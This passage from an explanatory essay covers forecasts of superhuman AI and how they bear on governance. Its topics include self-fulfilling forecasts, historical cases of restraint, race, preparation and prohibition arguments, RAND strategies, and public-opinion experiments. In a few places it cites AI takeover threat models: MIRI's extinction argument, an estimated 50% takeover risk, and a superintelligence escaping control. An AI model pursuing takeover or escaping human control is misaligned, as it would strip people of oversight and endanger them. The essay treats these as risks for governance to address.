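A forecaster who publishes 0.6 lowers the true chance to 0.42, so her forecast is wrong because people responded to it. If she corrects it to 0.42, governments relax a little and the chance rises to about 0.47. Further corrections settle at 0.6/1.3, or about 0.46, where the published forecast equals the chance that results from publishing it.

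She could also publish the conditional forecast "0.6 if governments do nothing", which has the advantage of staying true however governments react. An unconditional forecast gives her an incentive to mislead if she wants to prevent superhuman AI. In this example, falsely claiming certainty would be most effective, since R(1) is only 0.3, though it would presumably work less well the second time.

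Publishing a forecast can also make superhuman AI more likely. Suppose the chance is 0.4 if nobody publishes anything, and publishing a forecast of p adds 0.4p because rival companies speed up. A forecast of 0.4 would raise the chance to 0.56. A forecast of about 0.67 would be accurate, but more than a third of that chance would come from its publication.

Some critics doubt that society reacts smoothly enough for the 1954 results to apply. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites authors who conclude that the results rarely apply. Political reactions can be abrupt. Suppose a legislature bans superhuman AI if the forecast is 0.5 or more and otherwise does nothing, and a ban lowers the chance of superhuman AI from 0.6 to 0.2. A forecast of 0.5 or more then makes the chance 0.2, and any lower forecast leaves it at 0.6, so no forecast confirms itself. But if the forecaster doesn't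 know the legislature's threshold, her estimate of the chance changes gradually with the forecast she publishes, and a self-confirming forecast may exist again.

Forecasts have limits even without jumps. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that even in a well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

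A forecast can match the results it produces and still be poor. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as she predicts, while making the largest possible errors. For example, publishing 50% might make an event happen half the time, while publishing 0% would ensure that it never happens. Both forecasts would be calibrated, but only the 0% forecast would let people know the outcome in advance.

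Forecasts of superhuman AI are harder to judge afterwards because they can affect the outcome. If it arrives on schedule, the forecast may have helped to cause it, and if it doesn't, the forecasters may have been wrong or governments may have acted to delay or prevent it. Jedlička expects the reaction to matter a great deal and coins the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of superhuman AI, possibly before the technology exists.

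### The Swift Centre's forecast of a slowdown

Forecasters can directly estimate how likely people are to slow AI down. Macroscopic Ventures commissioned the Swift Centre, a forecasting organization, to ask a panel how long deliberate pacing would delay TED-AI. Oscar published the results for Macroscopic on 8 December 2026 in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*. The panel gave a 19% chance that pacing of any kind, voluntary or compulsory, would delay TED-AI by a year or more.

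The forecasters therefore thought a long delay was unlikely but quite possible. They were predicting what people will do, so the other 81% includes every future in which governments could have slowed AI down but chose not to. They did not estimate the chance that people prevent TED-AI altogether.

Short delays seemed much easier to achieve. Some forecasters thought existing safety measures might already have caused a month's delay. Longer delays would probably need government action, because many companies would struggle to agree on a voluntary slowdown. Governments might act only after AI caused a catastrophe. The panel thought US states were more likely than the federal government to attempt pacing but less able to cause a major delay. A federal law would need either the president's support or a two-thirds vote in both chambers of Congress.

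The forecasters' major disagreements included how quickly China would catch up if the United States slowed down alone and how likely the two countries were to reach a deal. Their estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would stretch to two years ranged from 17% to 80%.

Oscar then added the panel's delays to the AI Futures Project's timelines, which assume no more pacing than in the recent past. The average delay was about eight months and the median about four. This made the median date for TED-AI seven to nine months later.

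This assumes pacing is equally likely whether TED-AI is one year away or ten, which is doubtful. The forecasters split into two groups on whether a US government mandate would cause at least a month's delay. Four put the chance at 25–30% and four at 55–70%, and the lower group tended to have the shortest timelines. Shorter timelines give governments less time to understand the problem and pass a law. A one-year delay also requires halving the speed of progress if TED-AI is one year away, but slowing it by only about 9% if it is ten years away.

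Suppose, with invented numbers, that TED-AI has a 50% chance of arriving in 2027 without pacing. If every timeline has a 19% chance of a year's delay, the chance of arrival in 2027 falls to about 40%. If the chance of delay is instead 8% when TED-AI is due in 2027 and 30% when it is due later, the average is still 19%, but the chance of arrival in 2027 falls only to 46%, because many of the delays occur in futures where TED-AI was coming late anyway. If the real pattern is like this, seven to nine months is probably too much.

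The evidence for the pattern is thin, since it comes from eight people and concerns only government mandates. A short timeline could also make pacing more likely, because rapid progress is frightening and companies can act faster than legislatures. Oscar acknowledges both effects and expects the first to be stronger, but leaves it out of the calculation. A better survey would ask each forecaster for the chance of pacing if TED-AI were due in 2027 and if it were due in 2032.

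### Kennedy's nuclear forecast

History is a more direct test of whether people can restrain a powerful technology. One clear success is enough to refute the claim that they never can, but whether it suggests they could restrain AI depends on how similar the cases are.

In March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing as many as twenty-five. People often quote these numbers without his condition, "unless we are successful". Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and he meant the forecast to help prevent the outcome it described.

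The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water that August. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let the five countries that had already tested a bomb keep their weapons. Other members promised not to acquire any and accepted inspections, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of negotiations on disarmament.

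Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, more than sixty years after Kennedy spoke. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

The treaty was only part of the reason that Kennedy's forecast didn't come true. American security guarantees gave allies such as West Germany and Japan less need for a bomb, and American pressure helped stop programs in South Korea and Taiwan. Kennedy may also have been counting countries that could build a bomb but never wanted one badly enough. His forecast was most likely both partly self-defeating and too high to begin with.

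AI most resembles nuclear weapons in verification. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which take large facilities to produce and which inspectors can measure. Frontier AI needs advanced chips in large data centers, which are also hard to hide. But unlike a bomb, a trained model can be copied, and anyone who steals its files can run it on suitable hardware.

The treaty also had an easier goal, which was to limit how many countries had nuclear weapons after several had already built them. It is considered a success even though nine countries have them. If a single uncontrolled superintelligence would be a catastrophe, preventing it is more like preventing the first bomb, which nobody managed to do.

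### Recombinant DNA and human cloning

In July 1974, eleven scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter warning about recombinant DNA, then a new technique for joining genetic material from different organisms. They feared that some experiments would create bacteria that resisted antibiotics or carried genes from cancer viruses. They gave no date or probability for such an outcome. They asked researchers everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments until they understood the dangers better, and researchers generally complied.

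About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California the following February. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safety precautions for riskier experiments, and to keep postponing the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health turned this agreement into detailed guidelines in 1976, then relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated. The feared epidemics never happened, perhaps partly because of the precautions, but many scientists came to think the danger had been small from the start.

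Asilomar shows that researchers can pause voluntarily, across borders, before anyone has been hurt. But the pause was short and almost everyone expected the work to resume, so researchers gave up little. Most of them worked at universities or public institutes that depended on government grants. Berg wrote in 2008 that the growth of commercial research had made such agreements harder. AI researchers mostly work for competing companies, and a pause would delay what their investors are paying for.

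Human reproductive cloning is a better example of a technology that people called inevitable but did not use. In 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, and some commentators thought a cloned baby was only a matter of time. The American physicist Richard Seed soon said he would clone a human, and two fertility doctors announced a similar plan in 2001. At the end of 2002 a company founded by a religious sect claimed to have succeeded but never produced any evidence.

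Dozens of countries banned reproductive cloning, and the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005. Nearly thirty years after Dolly the sheep, nobody has shown that a cloned human has been born. At first this was partly because the technique worked so badly, as Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs. But scientists in Shanghai announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys, so technical difficulty is now a weaker explanation.

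This is strong evidence against strong determinism, but only weak evidence against the race argument. Hardly anyone wanted a cloned baby, and a country that banned cloning lost nothing to one that didn't, so racing alone never had the 90-point payoff shown in the table.

### The Soviet germ weapons program

Restraint failed badly with biological weapons, which at least the Soviet Union believed offered a military advantage. President Nixon ended the American offensive program in 1969. Officials had judged germ weapons unreliable and of little use to a country with nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, was based on the prediction that other governments would also find them easy to give up. It banned their development and possession but had no system of inspections.

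The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, then greatly expanded its weapons program. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. The whole program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, wrote that he had believed the Americans were secretly doing the same. If his superiors believed it too, this was close to Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy, because a false belief about a rival helped keep a one-sided arms race going.

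Most members of the convention seem to have kept their promise, and the American program stayed closed. But the country with the most to gain cheated on an enormous scale, which is what the payoff table implies when the chance of getting caught is low.

Of the four cases, this is the most worrying for an AI agreement, because it involved two rival superpowers and a technology with both civilian and military uses. AI might be easier to inspect in one respect, because the largest AI data centers use so much electricity that they are hard to hide, whereas a germ weapons plant looks much like a vaccine plant. That advantage would shrink if better algorithms let a small, hidden site do the work of a large one.

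The other difference is how long inspectors have to find a violation. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet program only when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, seventeen years after the treaty opened for signature. If the forecasts for 2027 are roughly right, inspectors of an AI agreement would have to find a secret project within months.

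## If superhuman AI is coming, is the case for governance weaker or stronger?

People who accept the same forecast often draw opposite conclusions from it. Suppose superhuman AI will probably arrive within a few years unless somebody slows it down. Some people see this as a reason not to regulate it, because rules would only let another company or country take the lead. Others conclude that their own country must build it first, that governments should prepare for it, or that governments should ban it while they still can.

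The forecast alone can't settle which policy is right, because each also relies on premises about whether superhuman AI will arrive, when, how safely, and under whose control. A government with no power over whether it arrives could still have plenty of power over when and how it does.

### Futility

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that trying to prevent advanced AI is hopeless. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Their argument goes roughly like this:

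1. Societies can't forgo a technology that gives its users quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages.
2. AI that fully replaces human workers gives such advantages.
3. Therefore somebody will build it, whatever anyone else decides.
4. Therefore people should hurry it along instead of resisting it.

Barnett and colleagues support the first premise with the history of invention. Two people independently discovered the modern way of smelting aluminum in 1886, and lawyers for two rival inventors of the telephone filed patent papers on the same day in 1876. The Spanish and the Aztecs had been apart for over 10,000 years when they met, yet both had irrigation, currency and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that humanity finds roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order. They compare technological progress to a stream running into a valley, which barriers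 can delay but not stop.

Luke Drago, who co-founded the startup Workshop Labs, answers that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never on carts. In *Technocalvinism*, he also complains that the theory is unfalsifiable, because its defenders can always say that a technology people did without wasn't important enough to count.

A bigger problem is that simultaneous discovery only shows that no single inventor was essential. Nobody was trying to stop the telephone, for example. Barnett and colleagues do mention failed attempts at control, including Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery and American restrictions on encryption in the 1990s. But both governments were trying to contain something people had already built, which is harder than agreeing not to build it.

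Even if the first three steps are right, the fourth doesn't follow. Barnett and colleagues concede that it may be possible to delay a powerful technology or regulate its use, so its timing and use remain open. They also treat the date as a choice, writing that the only real choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to do it, and they end by inviting engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". Drago finds it odd to recruit for something inevitable. People can hasten something they can't prevent, so the invitation isn't contradictory, but if a startup can speed up automation, a government can probably delay it.

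Even if nobody can prevent full automation, they need to show that delay would be bad before concluding that nobody should slow it down. They believe it would be, because they expect full automation to bring medical cures and enormous wealth. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technodeterminist, points out that they defend inevitability at length but give the benefits, on which their policy depends, only a paragraph and a half, without evidence.

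It depends very little on short timelines. Ege Erdil, one of the three, is the forecaster who has argued for timelines of several decades.

### The race

The version of futility that politicians use is about China. David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", warned in June 2026 that overregulation could cost the United States its lead, which he put at six to nine months, according to Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. President Trump rejects a slowdown for much the same reason, as Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump. The premises are:

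1. Somebody will build superhuman AI soon, whatever any one country does.
2. Whoever builds it first will gain a large and lasting advantage.
3. It is better for the United States to have that advantage than China.
4. Regulation would slow American companies and not Chinese ones.

So the United States should regulate as little as possible. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepted much of this argument in January 2026, when he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that stopping or even substantially slowing AI was untenable because authoritarian countries would keep going. By November, according to Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0* (2026), he was proposing a legal "speed limit" on AI that builds better AI.

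The fourth premise is false for some rules. A law that makes companies protect their models from thieves helps preserve a lead. Other rules cause delays, but a country that is six to nine months ahead can spend two of those months on safety tests and still be ahead. This margin could shrink if AI improves faster, because each month of delay would then give up more progress. A country with no lead would fall behind if it spent two months on tests. That is a reason to want a lead, but it doesn't justify refusing to use part of one for safety.

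The third premise is about how superhuman AI arrives. People who think American companies would handle it more responsibly need a reason to expect this, and enforceable rules would be one of the better reasons. The winner's advantage also depends on whether it can control what it has built. If Paul Christiano is right that full-speed development carries roughly a 50% risk of an AI takeover, the winner may not get the advantage at all.

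The second premise raises a different problem. If the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest, its rivals have strong reason to stop it. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* warns that they might threaten sabotage rather than give up power. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* goes further and suggests that a country's growing confidence in victory could provoke extreme responses, possibly nuclear ones. Being close to winning therefore becomes more dangerous as the expected advantage grows. RAND researcher Michael Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

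A valuable prize is also a reason to negotiate early. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, point out that a guaranteed 20% of the world's power is worth more to a country than a 20% chance of all of it. The United States and China could both gain by agreeing that the winner will share the benefits and respect the loser's sovereignty. They would have to agree before either wins, because the winner would have no reason to sign. But the promise is worth little if nobody can enforce it, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making it credible would be very hard.

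### Preparation

William MacAskill, a philosopher, and Fin Moorhouse wrote their paper for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They put the chance of an intelligence explosion this century above 50%, and think it could easily start in the next ten years. They argue that this makes governance more important:

1. AI that can replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years.
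2. People would then face many decisions that are hard to reverse, with little time to make each one.
3. Some of those decisions will go better if people prepare, and people can't leave all of the work to the AI.

To illustrate the second premise, they imagine the century after 1925 compressed into a decade. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that if he and his colleagues had needed to decide within a day, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

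The third premise needs the most defense. If superintelligence turns out to be safe, why not ask it to solve the other problems? MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that this is right for some of them. There is little point in searching by hand for new drugs if AI will soon do it far better. They give several kinds of problem for which it is wrong:

- Some come too early. A person could use moderately advanced AI to seize control of a country before anyone has a superintelligence to help prevent it, and would then control the superintelligence too.
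- Precedents last. They expected governments to make major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last big treaty had stood for nearly sixty years.
- Some work is slow however clever the adviser. Treaties take years to negotiate, and politicians and chief executives serve for years, so the people in charge during an intelligence explosion may already be in office when it starts.

This argument holds even if superhuman AI is inevitable, since it concerns only when and how it arrives. It also doesn't require certainty that superhuman AI is coming. MacAskill and Moorhouse think much of the preparation would waste little if the intelligence explosion never happens. For example, a company can promise to adopt certain protections if its AI shows a specified dangerous ability. Until then, it has to do little more than test for that ability.

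People who think governance matters more can still want less regulation in some areas. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to remove rules that stop civil servants from using the best AI models. They also list speeding up AI research now as a way to make the later explosion less sudden, because fewer easy improvements would be left to find. And they partly accept the race argument, since they think rules that slow development would probably need international agreement. Otherwise the rules could favor countries that ignored them.

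Rules can also entrench incumbents. Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $5 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue will hardly notice, but a startup with $3 million can't pay. The Decoder reported in January 2026 that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition in this way. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks asked in September why AI companies need the government's approval to slow down.

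One answer to Sacks is that a company that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to those that don't, whereas a law applies to everyone. His question is still a fair test of sincerity, because a company that thinks disaster is near should be willing to make some sacrifice before the law forces it to. As for entrenchment, legislators can exempt small developers that are not close to the frontier. That exemption doesn't help a small company that wants to catch up, so safety and competition do conflict at the frontier. The entrenchment objection is about which rules to write, and it would apply just as well if superhuman AI were fifty years away.

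### Prohibition

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks preparation of this kind isn't nearly enough. Its case in *The Problem*, first published in December 2024, comes down to three claims:

1. If researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, the expected result is human extinction.
2. They may do so soon.
3. Governments can prevent it with a sufficiently aggressive policy response.

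MIRI gives four reasons for the first claim: AI won't stop at human level, a superintelligence will very probably pursue goals, those goals will very probably be the wrong ones, and people could not survive this mistake. Its example of AI passing human level quickly is AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with no knowledge of the board game Go and could beat every human player within three days.

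MIRI would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. The forecast affects how urgent a ban is, but the reason for a ban is the danger. An early arrival would not justify prohibiting superintelligence if it were safe. A deadly superintelligence would still need to be banned if it were further off, though governments would have more time to do it.

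In September, Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, called on governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026).

Of the four cases, only the case for a ban is incompatible with the inevitability claim. But it is compatible with the weaker claim that people will build superintelligence eventually. MIRI's warning is about current methods, so a ban would be worth having if it lasted until researchers found better ones. Even a ban that was certain to fail eventually might hold for decades. To someone who accepts MIRI's first claim, a few decades would be an enormous gain, though Barnett and colleagues would say that this only delays the inevitable.

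*AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's plan for a slowdown until 2040, has a similar purpose. It would also make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. That is close to the opposite of entrenching incumbents, and it conflicts with the race argument because it deliberately gives up the lead.

Supporters of prohibition and supporters of preparation disagree mainly about MIRI's first claim. MacAskill and Moorhouse also take the risk of an AI takeover seriously, but they think there is a good chance of building superintelligence that people can control, and most of their proposals are for that case. Rules on who owns asteroids, for example, would be useless if AI killed everyone. Someone who thinks extinction is the default outcome should put nearly all their effort into preventing or delaying superintelligence,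 whereas someone who gives it a 10% chance has good reason to also prepare for superintelligence that people can control.

Short timelines make a ban more urgent but also harder to write well. RAND has run exercises in which participants advise a simulated US government during an AI crisis. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found in *Infinite Potential* that the advice depended on how much time players thought they had. Those who saw an advantage in moving first wanted to bypass the normal process of government. A legislature that rushed in the same way might define superintelligence so broadly that it banned useful medical software, or so narrowly that developers could avoid the ban.

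A limit on computing power is easier to define, but it goes out of date. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls to about a third each year. After three years, a developer could stay under the limit with a model that would have needed about 27 times as much computation when the limit was set. A hurried law that uses such a limit needs a quick way to revise the number.

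### Collingridge's dilemma

Governments face a version of this problem with every new technology. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge observed that people can easily change a technology while it is young, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is so embedded in the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of cars. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the worst problem with them was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

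Both halves of the dilemma could be worse than usual for superhuman AI. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so people disagree about whether it would cure cancer, kill everyone or do neither. If it did escape human control, changing it might be impossible rather than just difficult. There could also be very little time between learning its effects and losing the ability to respond. Amodei notes that Congress can take several years to act, often because governments are usually right not to use their powers hastily, but that in those years AI could go from an amusing toy to "the full country of geniuses".

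A forecast gives a government some of the early knowledge that Collingridge thought it would lack. This knowledge is poor, since expert timelines vary widely, and it is mostly about dates and abilities, not effects. But waiting for better knowledge is also dangerous. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that by the time anyone is certain that an intelligence explosion is coming, it will be too late to prepare. They borrow the term "evidence dilemma" for this problem, and compare waiting to buying home insurance after seeing smoke come under the kitchen door.

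Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to correct later, rather than trying to predict better. A law is easier to correct if it expires after three years unless the legislature renews it, or if it lets a regulator change a technical limit. The National Institutes of Health loosened its recombinant DNA guidelines in this way. AI rules must also be easy to tighten, because a government that starts with weak rules may need to strengthen them within weeks.

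### Costs when the date is uncertain

A government can choose sensibly between policies without knowing when superhuman AI will arrive. In the invented example below, it can wait for clear evidence of danger, prepare now by hiring inspectors and writing emergency plans, or ban frontier development. The first two columns of numbers give the total cost of each policy, in arbitrary units, if superhuman AI comes soon and if it comes late. The other columns give the average cost for three chances that AI comes soon.

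| Policy | AI comes soon | AI comes late | 10% chance of soon | 50% chance of soon | 70% chance of soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 10 | 50 | 70 |
| Prepare | 40 | 2 | 5.8 | 21 | 28.6 |
| Ban | 20 | 30 | 29 | 25 | 23 |

Preparing wastes 2 units if AI comes late but saves 60 if it comes soon. If p is the chance that AI comes soon, the expected loss is 100p from waiting and 40p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 38p, from preparing. Preparing has a lower expected loss than waiting whenever p is above about 3%. The ban has an expected loss of 30 − 10p, which is the lowest of the three only when p is above about 58%.

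Two forecasters who give superhuman AI a 10% and a 50% chance of coming soon should therefore choose the same policy, even though they disagree a great deal about the technology. So long timelines are a weaker argument against governance than they seem. If "soon" means by 2039, experts on the LEAP panel gave AGI roughly a 20% chance, far above the 3% at which preparation becomes worthwhile.

The result depends on the numbers I assumed, which are generous to preparation. If inspectors and emergency plans were nearly useless, reducing the harm from early AI only from 100 to 95, preparing would be worthwhile only when p was above about 29%. Someone who objects to a policy should therefore say which number they think is wrong. "It won't help" is an objection to the 40 (the harm from early AI with preparation), "it will strangle the industry" is an objection to the 2 (the burden of preparing),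 and "AI is decades away" is an objection only to p.

### RAND's "Freedom of Action" strategy

RAND, an American research organization that advises the government, applied this kind of reasoning to superintelligence in its September 2026 paper, *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence*. Clark (2026) summarizes the paper in *Import AI 473*. RAND mainly recommends spending money now to keep several strategies available, because nobody knows which will prove right. It calls this "Freedom of Action".

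RAND describes seven strategies. In three of them, the United States tries to live with advanced AI by dominating its development, by developing it jointly with other countries including China, or by preparing society through voluntary commitments, testing and incident reporting. Three more are forms of denial: a verified global moratorium, a halt at home combined with threats to destroy foreign programs, and, as a last resort, self-sufficient settlements where some people could survive. The last, acceleration, relies on markets and competition to make AI safe as a byproduct of making it useful.

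The choice between them depends on five uncertainties, and these correspond closely to the disputed premises in the arguments above:

| Uncertainty | What depends on it |
|---|---|
| How close is AI to being too dangerous to be worth the benefits? | A ban is urgent if it is close. Acceleration is easier to defend if it isn't. |
| Can people and advanced AI coexist stably? | Preparation assumes that they can. |
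| Can countries cooperate to hold back? | The futility argument assumes that they can't. An agreed ban assumes that they can. |
| Can one country gain a decisive lead? | The race argument assumes that it can. |
| Can a country suppress its rivals' AI programs? | A ban without everyone's agreement assumes that it can. |

RAND recommends four kinds of investment to keep these options open: AI safety and preparing society for disruption, tools for monitoring AI and verifying agreements, modernizing the national security agencies, and helping citizens, companies and officials respond to a crisis. Verification tools, for example, are a cheap way to keep options open. A moratorium and joint development with China would both require them, and a government that never signs either agreement loses only the money it spent on the tools.

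Other RAND work has the same aim. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, look for "no-regret steps", which are worth taking whichever strategy the country later adopts. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, rather than winning the race or restricting progress. None of this requires superhuman AI to be inevitable. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, RAND describes planning for AGI "whenever and however it arrives, if it arrives".

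But governments can't keep every option open for long, because AI companies keep working while officials prepare. If a verification system takes three years to build and top-expert-dominating AI arrives in 2027, the moratorium will stop being an option before anyone has formally rejected it. On short timelines, Freedom of Action could turn into acceleration with better emergency plans. To avoid this, a government would have to slow development enough to finish its preparations, and slowing development is one of the options it hoped to postpone.

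The strategy's two goals, American advantage and human survival, can also conflict. When the United States equips its military agencies to exploit AI, China may see this as preparation for dominance and become less willing to join a moratorium.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks current American policy is mostly acceleration. He compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on seatbelts, headlights or brakes. Anthropic would gain from some of the spending RAND recommends, though this doesn't make his description wrong.

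### The case for waiting

A skeptic can accept the arithmetic above and still prefer to wait. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that preparing for superintelligence may be easier once people know what they are dealing with. A regulator who had written detailed AI rules in 2015 would probably have aimed them at the wrong technology. Bad rules also tend to last, because companies organize themselves around them and officials build careers on enforcing them. And mistakenly delaying useful AI could lead to deaths that it would have prevented.

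RAND's acceleration strategy includes a stronger claim, that constraining AI is more dangerous than developing it. That could be true if, for instance, advanced AI were the best defense against engineered pandemics. People who hold this view would enter a large cost in the table for a ban, and perhaps for preparation too.

The value of waiting depends mainly on whether a warning will come in time. In the table, waiting costs 100 if AI comes soon because the government learns of the danger too late to act. If it instead had a 90% chance of a warning early enough to prepare just as well as if it had started now, the expected cost of waiting if AI comes soon would be 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 100 = 46, and preparing now would be worthwhile only if p is above 25%. With a 50% chance of a timely warning, that threshold falls to about 6%.

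So a skeptic who wants to wait should want very good warnings, and those require the government to see what is happening inside AI companies. Waiting would be much safer if a law made companies report how far they had automated their own research, and such a law is a form of preparation. Anthropic's redactions in METR's report suggest that companies won't always volunteer this information.

Even a timely warning helps only with measures that governments can take quickly. A legislature can vote for emergency spending in a week, so it loses little by waiting to see whether the money is needed. Training several hundred inspectors or negotiating a treaty with China takes longer.

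## Does telling people that advanced AI is near change what they want from government?

Experiments can show what people conclude from a forecast that advanced AI is near, at least in the minutes after they read it. Researchers randomly assign people to read different messages about AI, then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, any difference between the groups' answers that is too large to be luck must come from the messages.

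So far, telling people that advanced AI is near appears to have little effect on what they want from government. Messages about AI often make people more worried, and some raise demand for government action by a few percentage points. But they seldom change support for a particular policy, and there is very little evidence that they lead people to act.

Concern about AI, support for policies and willingness to act are separate outcomes, so an experiment that measures one may reveal little about the others. For example, someone can worry about AI every day and still oppose a basic income, or favor strict rules but never sign a petition for them.

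### Job losses in 2026, 2030 or 2060

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran the most direct test, published in the *Journal of Politics* as *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). In March 2024 they randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The date given was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The control group saw no timeline.

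Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, and said how worried they were about it. They also rated several policies, including limits on automation, government funding for job retraining, and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work).

Shorter timelines generally did not make people more concerned about job loss, and did not raise support for any of these three policies. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three forecast groups and compared them with the control group, they found that reading a forecast increased concern about technological unemployment but did not change policy preferences.

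One result even points the wrong way. Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), an article from Menon's university. The researchers suggest that the later date may have seemed more credible. It could also be chance, since one group's increase can be statistically significant and another's not without any real difference between the two. (The same article says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to square with the paper's abstract.)

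### Why a nearer date should have mattered

Menon and Zhang based their study on construal level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed. According to the theory, people think about distant things abstractly and near things concretely. For example, someone might think of a wedding next year as a celebration with friends, but the day before it they think about ironing a shirt and catching a train. Besides time and space, distance can be social (it will happen to people unlike me) or hypothetical (it probably won't happen at all).

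Applied to AI, the theory suggests a chain of effects:

1. An earlier date makes job losses feel closer.
2. People picture a close threat more concretely, so it worries them more.
3. Worried people want the government to protect them.

The first step could fail because the four kinds of distance can work against each other. In March 2024, a forecast of mass job losses by 2026 brought the threat closer in time, but many readers probably found it far-fetched, which made the threat more distant in the hypothetical sense. The 2060 forecast was distant in time but believable. This could explain the odd result for 2060.

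The third step is doubtful too. According to the same theory, people think more about practical difficulties when something is near. People who like the idea of a basic income in 2060 may worry about how to fit one into the next budget in 2026. An early date for advanced AI could therefore make the policy look worse while making the threat look more serious.

Menon and Zhang note that their results agree with a larger literature, in which making people feel closer to a risk does not necessarily increase their support for policies against it.

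### What the null result rules out

A null result is a failure to detect an effect, so its meaning depends on how large an effect the experiment could have detected. If Menon and Zhang's four groups were equal, each had about 610 people. Suppose half of the public would say yes to some policy. The difference between two groups of this size then has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/610 + 1/610)) ≈ 0.029,

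or 2.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 5.6 points either way. An observed difference close to zero would rule out the possibility that an earlier date raises support by ten points, but not that it raises it by three. An experiment with this precision would miss a real effect of four points about seven times in ten. Comparing the control group with all three forecast groups together reduces the margin only to about 4.6 points. (Questions with more than two possible answers, or statistical adjustments for age and education, could make the real study somewhat more precise.)

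The forecasts barely changed people's estimates of when automation would happen. Participants who read about AI's rapid development thought automation might come somewhat sooner, but UC Merced reports no meaningful change in their views on when job losses would occur. Menon and Zhang conclude that Americans' beliefs about automation risks "are stubborn".

So the experiment shows what happens when people are told that transformative AI is near, but very little about what they would want if they believed it. Roughly speaking,

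change in support = share of readers persuaded × effect of being persuaded.

Suppose a forecast persuades 10% of its readers, and persuasion makes a reader 20 percentage points more likely to support limits on automation. Average support would then rise by 2 points, and the experiment would fail to detect this about nine times in ten, even though the belief has a large effect.

The combined effect is evidently small, and it is the one that matters to a campaigner deciding whether to put a date for advanced AI in a leaflet. This experiment couldn't measure well the effect of being persuaded, which someone would need to know to predict public opinion in a year when AI is visibly replacing people.

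### Other warnings about jobs

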